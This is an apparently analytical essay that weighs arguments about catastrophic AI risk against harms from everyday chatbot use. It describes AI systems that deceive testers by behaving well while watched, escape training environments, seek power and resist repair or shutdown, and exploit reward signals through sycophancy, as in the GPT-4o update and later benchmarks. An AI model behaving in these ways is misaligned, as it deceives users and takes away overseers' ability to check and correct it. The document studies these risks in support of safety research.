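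The psychologist Steven Pinker has pointed out that plenty of clever people have no wish to dominate anyone. Carlsmith thinks this is due more to their circumstances than to their intelligence. People live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws and moral constraints, and for most of them pursuing great power would be a waste of effort. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system much better than people at hacking or persuasion might be able to gain power that easily.

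A better objection is that a system can have a wrong goal without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should supply. People might die, but the system doesn't take over extra computers or resist repair. Developers will penalise any grab for power that they see in training, and this might produce systems that never consider one. Carlsmith agrees that this would be excellent news. But he worries that such a system would have to know enough about the world to recognise that power would help, and still pass over every plan that used it. He calls this "a delicate dance". He also says this step in his argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. He seems right, because the step depends on how real training works, which reasoning about goals in general can't settle.

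Short-term goals would help too, because a system that pursues nothing beyond the next hour has no use for power that takes a year to acquire. But companies run factories and years-long experiments, so they will want systems with long-term goals.

### When people can't check the work

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

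El Louadi replies that in sixty years nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. By his account, self-improvement experiments make modest gains for one or two rounds and then level off, and human researchers devised every major new design between 2023 and 2025. He also reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although spending on research had risen roughly fivefold since 2020. That slowdown is weak evidence, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach it. The absence of an explosion up to November 2025, when he wrote, is better evidence, but Good would have predicted it too, because an explosion can't happen until machines are good at designing machines.

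Carlsmith assumes much less than Good does. He puts less weight than many earlier writers on self-improvement and on a sudden leap in ability. His argument only requires systems to become so good at a few important tasks that people can't follow what they are doing. Developers already find their systems hard to follow. An engineer designs a bridge part by part from known physical principles, but developers choose a language model's size, data and rewards, then run experiments to find out what they have made.

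Experiments are least reliable on a system that can recognise them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which breaks Carlsmith's premises into separate claims, lists as a precondition that some systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. It treats this awareness separately from the claim that misaligned systems will seek power, and a system could have the awareness without seeking power.

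Something similar can happen without any awareness or planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. After each mutation, his program tested the new organism in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and start again afterwards, because the program deleted only those that replicated quickly while being tested. When Ofria varied the test so that they couldn't easily detect it, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, and enough of them got through. Carlsmith includes the case as a rudimentary form of the problem.

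Narayanan and Kapoor expect a deceptive system to fail while it is still doing only minor work. Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks ordinary testing will expose many problems, and he is unsure how common successful deception will be, because it requires a system that has long-term goals and something to gain from release, and developers who miss the signs. Companies also have strong reasons to be careful. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. So Carlsmith worries less about obviously unsafe systems, which nobody would buy, than about useful ones that look safe to a company afraid of falling behind.

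### Errors that nobody can reverse

Carlsmith thinks a serious AI failure would be more like a leak of an engineered virus than a bridge collapse. The damage from a collapse stops and engineers learn from it, but a virus goes on spreading and becomes harder to contain. An AI system that was acquiring power could copy itself and work against the people trying to contain it. Most technologies became safe because people learned from accidents, so a technology whose first serious accident might leave no chance to recover needs much higher standards from the start. Carlsmith credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the principle that developers should build systems that never search for ways to kill them, rather than rely on the search to find nothing.

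Critch and Krueger use the word "prepotent" for AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and that people couldn't stop even if everyone agreed to try. They argue that such AI needn't exceed humans in general intelligence. It might be enough for the AI to be outstanding at research or at manipulating people, or to replicate very fast, as a virus does when it kills a far more intelligent host.

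People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, with breathable air, liquid water and moderate temperatures, while machines can work on Mars. Critch and Krueger infer that most possible future states of the Earth would kill us, so an unstoppable transformation would probably be fatal if nobody had tried to make it safe. The inference is sound but covers only the case where nobody tries. Developers don't pick systems at random, and most of them want to survive. Critch and Krueger accept that care reduces the danger but don't say how much would be enough.

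There may also be time to respond to early failures. Carlsmith can imagine AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and people containing the damage, then passing laws, recalling products and signing treaties. Countries have already held back from human cloning, and the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents. He sees several ways this could fail. Capabilities might advance too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures. Safer methods might cost more, leaving careful companies behind. Or systems might keep behaving well after release until a bid for power was worth the risk.

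Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to El Louadi, who rejects their argument, they hold that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity. The four steps don't support that much confidence, because things have a real chance of going well at each one, and even small chances add up.

### Checkpoints

Another reply accepts that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but points out that people would have to build it, supply it and leave it running. Pinker says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues, writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, and would have as much reason to preserve us as we have to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. They say it could do without us only in a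 fully automated economy, which is still a long way off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, said people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. He has since come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and set it out roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence can threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People must build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it have access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
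2. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

People who put catastrophic risk first have little confidence in any safeguard that applies only after an AI system exists. The system could make money on financial markets, hack into a weapons facility, and store copies of itself in many places. If it had become part of power grids and banking, shutting it down would also cause enormous disruption.

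This reply works partly by definition, since a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually every field and so would outwit whoever was guarding the switch. Carlsmith also worries about more limited systems, as do Critch and Krueger. The later checkpoints may work quite well against those, because a system that is excellent at hacking but can't run a chip factory still needs people who can.

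Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint is more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. Recognising the danger can be hard, because new abilities have sometimes appeared in models without warning, and tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but false explanations. Agreement can be hard too. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter requested.

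Even if people can prevent a catastrophe, they may fail to do so. Almost everyone who fears a catastrophe already accepts that it can be prevented, since research and treaties would otherwise be pointless. Yudkowsky and Soares, who by El Louadi's account want a moratorium, are asking for exactly what Pinker recommends, but they disagree with him about whether it will happen without a struggle.

### Carlsmith's estimate

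Carlsmith breaks his argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He multiplies these probabilities to estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
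| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| Some released systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Halving all six of his original probabilities gives about 0.08%, which is much smaller but still not negligible if everyone's life is at stake.

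### What chatbot restrictions would miss

Use restrictions govern customers' conversations with chatbots, but the system Carlsmith fears could cause a disaster without any customer. He describes "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of the environment where developers are training or testing it and gains influence outside. An age limit doesn't apply to a laboratory's own computers or to an agent that a business runs overnight on its accounts. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 weren't chatting with anyone.

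Suppose a company bars everyone under 18 from its companion chatbot, removes features that encourage dependence, and stops the chatbot from pretending to be human. It could still train a more capable model the following week, connect it to the company's internal systems and test it badly, without breaking any of the chatbot restrictions. People who put catastrophe first can therefore support these restrictions as child protection and still regard them as almost irrelevant to the danger that worries them most.

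The "almost" is necessary because Carlsmith's list of routes to power includes persuasion and making people more reliant on AI. A system that millions of people confide in every evening would have a head start. Rules against emotional dependence would limit that route, but rules that cover only minors would not protect most of the people worth manipulating, such as officials and engineers.

Work that puts catastrophic risk first includes restriction in a broader sense. Carlsmith discusses limiting what a system can do, for example by cutting off its internet access or building it for one narrow task. These measures constrain the system and its developer, regardless of who the customer is.

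### An illustrative sum

Even a small chance of extinction means a great many expected deaths. A simple calculation compares the deaths that alignment research might avert with those that chatbot restrictions might avert. All the inputs except the world population of 8.2 billion are invented for illustration.

Suppose a government has to choose between two programmes with the same cost. Restrictions on chatbots would avert 5,000 deaths over the next decade. Alignment research would reduce the risk of human extinction in that decade by some fraction of itself. The expected number of deaths that the research averts is:

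population × extinction risk × fraction of the risk removed

If research removes one hundredth of the extinction risk, it matches the restrictions when that risk is about 0.006%, because 8.2 billion × 0.00006 × 0.01 is roughly 5,000. By this calculation, anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than that should choose research. But if research removes only a millionth of the risk, the risk has to be about 61% for research to match the restrictions.

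| Fraction of the risk that research removes | Extinction risk at which the programmes tie |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.006% |
| One thousandth | 0.06% |
| One ten-thousandth | 0.6% |
| One hundred-thousandth | 6% |
| One millionth | 61% |

Disputes about such calculations usually concern the size of the risk, though the effect of research can matter far more. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His figures run to 2070 and include futures in which people survive but lose power, so they can't be used directly in this calculation, but they give an idea of how widely a careful person's guesses can vary. His estimates differ by a factor of 40, while the fractions of risk removed in the table differ by a factor of 10,000. If research removed less than about one part in 1.6 million of the risk, restrictions would be the better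 choice even if extinction were otherwise certain.

### Objections to the sum

The probabilities are made up. Someone who thinks human extinction by AI is absurd may still say "one in a thousand" to be polite, which becomes millions of expected deaths when multiplied by the world's population. Carlsmith acknowledges that his own central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can also make a risk look too small. Yudkowsky has criticised what he calls the Multiple Stage Fallacy, in which someone splits an argument into many stages and hesitates to give any of them a high probability, so the conclusion looks improbable.

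Carlsmith's defence is that people bet on the future whether or not they write down the odds. A government that ignores extinction is acting as if the risk were very small or impossible to reduce. This is a good reason to think about the risk, but a guess at the odds is still too imprecise to decide between programmes with similar calculated values.

Another objection is that people have duties to those who are suffering now. A mother whose son is in danger from a chatbot is owed help, and it would be grotesque to tell her that the money has a higher expected value elsewhere. This feeling deserves respect, but it doesn't separate the two programmes as clearly as it seems to. The expected-value calculation counts only people alive today, including her son, and nobody can say in advance which 5,000 people the restrictions would save, so those are statistical lives too. The duty is clearest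 for the company that makes the chatbot, which is obliged not to harm its users. Funding alignment research doesn't remove that duty. A government choosing how to protect people from harm done by others has more freedom to compare numbers.

The most damaging objection is that the case depends most on how much research would reduce the risk, which is hard to estimate. Carlsmith says he isn't assessing what would reduce the risk or how such work compares with other causes. Critch and Krueger describe 29 research directions but don't guarantee that any of them would help, and they admit that it is hard to tell how much risk additional safety work could remove. They point out that a technique that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. Partial success might also make dangerous systems more attractive to release, since a system that never does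 what its developers intend is hard to sell.

Suppose a research programme has a 51% chance of removing one hundredth of the risk and a 49% chance of adding the same amount. On average it removes only one five-thousandth of the risk, and the extinction risk needed for the programme to match the restrictions rises from 0.006% to 0.3%. If the odds are even, the expected benefit is zero, however likely extinction is.

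## The view that chatbot harm and catastrophic risk are one problem

Some people think that a chatbot that encourages a man's delusion and an AI agent that attacks a company go wrong for related reasons, so progress on either problem should help with the other. If they are right, a government doesn't have to choose between restricting chatbots and funding alignment research.

People who hold this view connect chatbot harm and catastrophic risk in three ways. The same training methods may produce both kinds of behaviour. Someone planning a catastrophe may get help from an ordinary chatbot. And small harms may add up to a threat to civilisation.

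The researchers who study these problems mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords to sort them into AI safety, which includes alignment, and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. They found that 83% of collaborations linked people from the same field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. They want the fields to collaborate because their technical work overlaps. For example, people need to see how a model reached its output both to explain why it rejected a loan application and to investigate whether it is hiding a goal.

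The split may be milder than the 83% suggests, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers matched keywords from both lists. A count of who works with whom also can't show whether they are working on the same problem.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The model that predicts people's ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback, known as the reward model, learns from their choices between pairs of answers to give each answer a score. The difference between two scores should predict how often people choose one answer over the other. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is:

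probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%, and if A scores two points more, it is 88%.

Developers then train the chatbot to raise its scores, while holding it close to its earlier behaviour so that it doesn't drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for what happens if this training works perfectly:

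new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) ÷ Z

Here β measures how strongly training favours high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this formula.

Suppose an amateur novelist asks a chatbot whether her manuscript is ready for publishers, and it isn't. The chatbot can flatter her or tell her the truth. Raters comparing the two answers choose the flattering one 55 times in 100. The gap in scores that reproduces this preference is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. If the chatbot flattered her 30% of the time before this training, the formula gives the following results:

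| Training pressure (β) | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

Only 55% of the raters preferred the flattering answer, but the trained chatbot flatters her three times in four at a pressure of 10 and nearly always at 20. Training treats the flattering answer as slightly better every time, so it keeps making that answer more likely until the chatbot's tendency towards its earlier behaviour balances the pressure.

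The same pressure can also increase honesty. If raters had chosen the truthful answer 55 times in 100, a pressure of 10 would have cut flattery from 30% to about 5%. The result therefore depends on which answer raters prefer, and that can vary from question to question.

Shapira and colleagues measured this by adding a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the rest.

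A company that tracked only the average rate of flattery could miss a change like this. Suppose raters lean 55 to 45 towards flattery on 35% of questions, and 55 to 45 towards the truth on the rest. At a pressure of 10, the chatbot in the example would still flatter about 30% of the time overall, but it would now flatter about 75% of the time on the first group of questions and about 5% of the time on the others.

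### Whether the raters are to blame

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), examined people's judgments, collected by Anthropic, of which answers were more helpful. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers.

Later work suggests that the raters are less to blame for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human choices and took into account whether the user was right, since agreeing with a correct statement isn't sycophancy. People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In all three collections, the most common result was that the two answers tied on agreeableness,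 and much of the preference for agreement came in cases where agreement was appropriate.

The results for individual datasets are less reassuring. When users made false claims about morals or their dealings with other people, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. It was minus 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to capture a range of values. The margin seems to depend a good deal on who rates the answers and in what setting. Raters may still be responsible even if their preference for agreement is weak, because the novelist example requires only a weak preference.

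In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case against the usual explanation. They tested three open models for three kinds of sycophancy, using copies the developers had released after every stage of training. By the end of the imitation stage, in which models learn from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

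The pattern varied by model. Tülu 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time at the start, 85% after the imitation stage and 92% after preference training. SmolLM3's rate of abandoning a correct answer when a user objected fell from 66% to 53% and then 48%. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreeing with opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewards answers a program can check. That stage did not reward approval, so learning to seek approval can't fully explain the behavior.

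These are small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Many of the examples they imitated were written by larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the small models could have picked up the flattery from those examples. Increases and decreases might also cancel out in the study's overall rates.

Whether flattery and catastrophe have a common cause depends partly on whether models learn to flatter through imitation or reward. A model that has copied a flattering style may do little more than repeat it, while one that has learned to pursue approval might find ways to get it that nobody demonstrated. The second is much closer to what alignment researchers fear, but either could give the novelist the same fawning reply.

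### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

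The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher information, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. It thinks the ratings probably made matters worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

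OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The update did well on its automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A small group of ordinary users tried the update and seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their reaction, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about a day.

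Users' approval had helped to cause the fault, and then helped the update pass the last check before release. This is the best evidence in the episode that chatbot harm and catastrophic risk have a common cause. If developers train a system on a signal and then use much the same signal to decide whether it is safe, any behaviour that exploits the signal will pass. Here the behaviour was flattery, which anyone reading the conversation could recognise, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A more capable system might exploit a signal in ways its developers couldn't see.

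This explanation comes from OpenAI, which described it as an early assessment. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from outside the company, calls the first account "paper thin". It also says that ChatGPT had reinforced some people's delusions before the update, and that the update made this much worse. The evidence is mostly anecdotes from a Rolling Stone article, and the commentary makes no claim about how often such cases occur. If ChatGPT was already reinforcing delusions, going back to the previous version would not have ended the problem.

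### A wrong goal or a profitable one

Yudkowsky and Soares see delusions fed by chatbots as a sign of misalignment. Nobody at OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT tell a sleepless man that he had discovered a secret of physics and that his family was too small-minded to understand. A chatbot asked in general terms can explain why people shouldn't encourage someone in that state, but in a long conversation it may encourage him anyway. On this reading, training produced a tendency that the developers didn't choose, and the model didn't behave well just because it could describe good behaviour. Carlsmith's swindler has the same gap between understanding and motive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this gap to become deadly in far more capable systems.

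Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* supports this reading by describing sycophancy as a way of exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate a model's answers.

The rival reading is that flattery served the company. People return to a chatbot that flatters them, and their return can help the company sell more subscriptions and attract more investment. If so, the model served its maker's interest quite well, and the fault lies in the business. Yang and colleagues lean toward this view, saying that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers, who choose the training data and tend to gain from the engagement that sycophancy brings. The remedy would then be to change what companies may profit from, and research into how models acquire goals would contribute little.

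OpenAI's conduct is mixed evidence on this question. Its published rules for its models' behaviour discourage sycophancy, and it withdrew an update that test users had liked. A company that cared only about engagement would have been slower to do that. But OpenAI had given more weight to those users' reaction than to its own testers' doubts, and it withdrew the update only after the sycophancy was public.

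The two readings differ partly over whose intention counts. A large company has written principles, sales targets and product managers with their own ambitions, and these can conflict. GPT-4o was misaligned with OpenAI's written rules but fairly well aligned with the user figures that led OpenAI to launch it.

If profit explains sycophancy, models from developers with no chatbot business should show less of it. Yet the final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, both agreed with users' opinions 93.5% of the time on the test that Yang and colleagues used, where 50% would be neutral. This is evidence against profit being a necessary cause of sycophancy, although the two models may have learned flattery from example answers that came from commercial models.

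Bhattacharjee and colleagues also produced the effect without a commercial motive. They had a Claude model write marking criteria for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model on criteria that promoted either a value or its opposite. Copies trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained to promote the opposites. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. But it shows how a decent-sounding aim can turn into a goal nobody intended, a problem alignment researchers have long described.

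Another test is whether companies could eliminate sycophancy if they wanted to. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement or praise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave in or flattered the user in 27% of the conversations, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 64%. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Of the failures, 94% came after the chatbot's first reply.

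Pulipaka and colleagues then gave the models standing instructions to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell to 3% for Astra and 7% for Gemini. But in separate conversations testing whether a chatbot responded properly to what users said about their feelings and circumstances, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42%. With a third set of instructions, which called for warmth as well as accuracy, Gemini's sycophancy fell to 25% and its replies were no colder than before. They had tuned these to their own test, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

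This divides the blame fairly clearly between business decisions and alignment. A company is making a business decision if it could more than halve its chatbot's flattery by rewriting the instructions but leaves them as they are. It has an alignment problem if a quarter of the conversations still go wrong after it has tried everything it knows.

Differences between companies also suggest that their choices matter. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal quarrels than about those at work.

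Product features can add sycophancy after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, and real memory systems are messier. Still, a company might add memory because customers find it convenient and unintentionally make its chatbot more sycophantic.

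The most useful evidence is probably in the companies' internal records. If they show that staff had measured sycophancy, knew how to reduce it, and kept it because users would otherwise spend less time with the product, that would support the business reading. Repeated failed attempts to reduce it would support the misalignment reading. A laboratory could also train separate copies of one model for approval, return visits and accuracy, then test which ones find new ways to please people in unfamiliar situations.

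Both readings could easily be true of the same product. A company's pursuit of engagement can lead it to choose a bad training target, and training can then amplify the target's flaws. Changing the company's incentives would remove that target, but developers would still need another, and training would amplify its flaws too.

### From flattery to a bid for power

Even if sycophancy is misalignment, it may reveal little about catastrophic risk. A chatbot can flatter someone in a single reply, without a plan or any knowledge of the wider world. The dangerous system Carlsmith describes has long-term goals and behaves well until it has something to gain by behaving badly. Telling it to put accuracy first wouldn't help if it complied only while people could check. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test models that use tools, so a low score on their benchmark isn't evidence of how a model would behave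 as an agent.

The argument for a common cause is more convincing when it is about method. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing sycophancy by subtracting points whenever a chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong. This requires a detector that recognises agreement. They warn that a chatbot trained against any practical detector may learn to exploit its errors, perhaps by agreeing through selective framing instead of open praise. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to train models on their automated judge for much the same reason.

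Anyone trying to stop an AI system from hiding its mistakes faces this difficulty too. Work on sycophancy is therefore a reasonable place to practise. Developers can repeat the experiments cheaply, and the failures are easy to see. Success might not carry over, though, to a system whose failures are harder to see.

### Help for people who mean harm

A chatbot can contribute to a catastrophe without having a wrong goal of its own. Someone could use it to learn how to make a pathogen, or use thousands of copies to manipulate voters. If that danger is serious, restricting what people may use chatbots for is also a way to guard against catastrophe.

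The best experiment on biology so far gives limited support to the fear. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work in biology. Among 153 participants, they found no significant difference on the main outcome. Such a trial is better evidence than a model's score on a biology exam, because a person can receive excellent written advice and still contaminate the samples.

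But a trial of 153 people can miss a real effect if success is rare. Suppose that 5 of 77 people without a language model had completed the work and 10 of 76 with one. The model would have doubled the success rate, yet a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six, so researchers wouldn't call it significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025. It is a reason to worry less about what those models could do for beginners, but it shows little about how much current models could help a trained biologist.

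The evidence on persuasion points the other way. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a questionnaire, since people may report a change of mind to be polite. But getting someone to donate is much easier than getting an engineer to reveal a password, and a donation doesn't show that the donor's views have changed for good.

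A chatbot can be sycophantic, adopting its user's opinions, without being good at persuading the user to change them, and vice versa, but the combination is more dangerous. Months of agreement might earn a chatbot trust that it, or whoever controls it, later uses to change the user's vote. A one-off experiment would miss this effect because it doesn't include those months of agreement.

The risk of misuse gives people who fear catastrophe a good reason to support some restrictions, such as blocking dangerous biology questions, checking the identity of people who ask for specialist help and watching for mass persuasion campaigns. But critics of companion chatbots usually want other restrictions, such as age limits and reminders that the chatbot isn't human, which would do little to stop a terrorist. People who download a model and run it on their own computers also escape rules that depend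 on a company supervising its accounts.

Misuse also does not connect chatbot harm with alignment if alignment means making a model do what its user intends, because a terrorist would want such a model. Aligning a model with its developer's intentions could help if the developer wanted it to refuse harmful requests, but the protection would then depend on the developer as well as on alignment research.

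### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe happens when many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood.

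On this view, ordinary AI harms belong to the early stages of a catastrophe, so it is a mistake to sort problems into present and existential ones before studying how they interact. For example, fake videos could destroy a country's trust in the news, automated fraud could make its banking unreliable, and chatbots could wear down people's ability to judge evidence. If a disputed election and a pandemic then came in the same winter, the country could collapse even though no single AI system caused it, and an investigator might not find a decision to blame.

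*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and co-authors, describes a different slow route. One co-author, David Krueger, also defined prepotent AI with Critch. The paper starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak. A government funded by oil can ignore its citizens more safely than one funded by their taxes, and AI could make every government similarly independent of its citizens.

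Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. People lose wages, and with them their influence as consumers. The government collects its taxes from automated companies and gives more weight to their interests. Meanwhile AI provides more of what people read and watch, and more of their companionship, so culture also depends less on human choices. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. For example, people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their incomes. All this could happen without any AI system seeking power, and with everyone involved acting sensibly, such as by buying the cheaper service or asking the better adviser.

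Everyday reliance on chatbots fits this account. A person who lets a chatbot choose her news, draft her messages and advise her on how to vote gives up a little influence each time. If a billion people do this, the combined loss could matter even if none of them is visibly harmed. Ghosh and colleagues' worry that people get less practice at thinking then seems to be about more than individual skill.

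The argument is weakest on irreversibility. A slow decline gives people time to notice and respond, and societies have abandoned dangerous habits before. Rich countries stopped using leaded petrol, for example, though it took decades. Kulveit and co-authors would reply that people could do this because governments still needed their votes and their work. That is fair, but it assumes that disempowerment will be well advanced before many people object, and workers usually object early on to losing their wages.

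If every harm helps to bring on the catastrophe, the accumulation theory also gives no guidance on which harms to tackle first. A chatbot that worsens one man's delusion may ruin his life without weakening his country's institutions. A slight loss of independent judgement among judges and officials might weaken them more, though it would produce no headlines or obvious victims. Someone who cares about accumulation should therefore rank chatbot harms quite differently from how a child psychiatrist would.

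Restrictions on conversation would also fail to address most of the risk that Kulveit and co-authors describe, which comes mainly from AI replacing people's work. An AI agent that does an accountant's job reduces her bargaining power even if nobody chats with it.

Alignment research might not help either, because the AI systems in this story can all do exactly what their developers and users intend. Reliable systems might even speed the process up, because companies will hand more work to software they can trust. People who want to restrict chatbots can therefore use accumulation to argue from existential risk without relying on alignment. The argument would support alignment research only if "alignment" were broadened to include whether companies and governments keep serving people.

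### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, accepts part of the one-problem view. He has said that current systems are misaligned, because they often do things their designers didn't want, and that this makes them useful for testing alignment methods. He is especially interested in training systems to be honest, which he expects to become harder and more important as people lose the ability to check the systems' answers. But his main reason for working on alignment is the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, which he has put at around 10 to 20%.

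Christiano therefore objects when people treat making an inoffensive product as the purpose of alignment. If a company uses alignment methods to make a chatbot extremely cautious and presents the result as a success for alignment, users who find the chatbot prissy may come to dislike alignment itself. He worries that a quarrel about what chatbots should be allowed to say could discredit the work meant to stop AI systems from killing people.

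He aims to give developers control over what their systems do. If the research succeeded, one company could offer a chatbot that writes erotica and another could offer one that refuses. Customers could choose between them, and legislators could decide what to forbid. He doesn't think it is his job as an alignment researcher to push for any of those choices, except to insist that nobody release a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

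This limits how much alignment research can reassure a parent worried about her son's companion chatbot. A company could use the same control to stop the chatbot from flattering him or to make it keep him talking all night.

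## How much harm ordinary chatbot use does

Some people have come to harm while using chatbots. The claim that everyday chatbot use is the most serious AI problem is much stronger. Evidence for it would have to show how many people chatbots hurt and how badly, and compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. Few studies make that comparison.

### Users in crisis

The largest figures come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), in which OpenAI used automated tools to estimate the share of users whose ChatGPT conversations show signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. The table converts those shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026.

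| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
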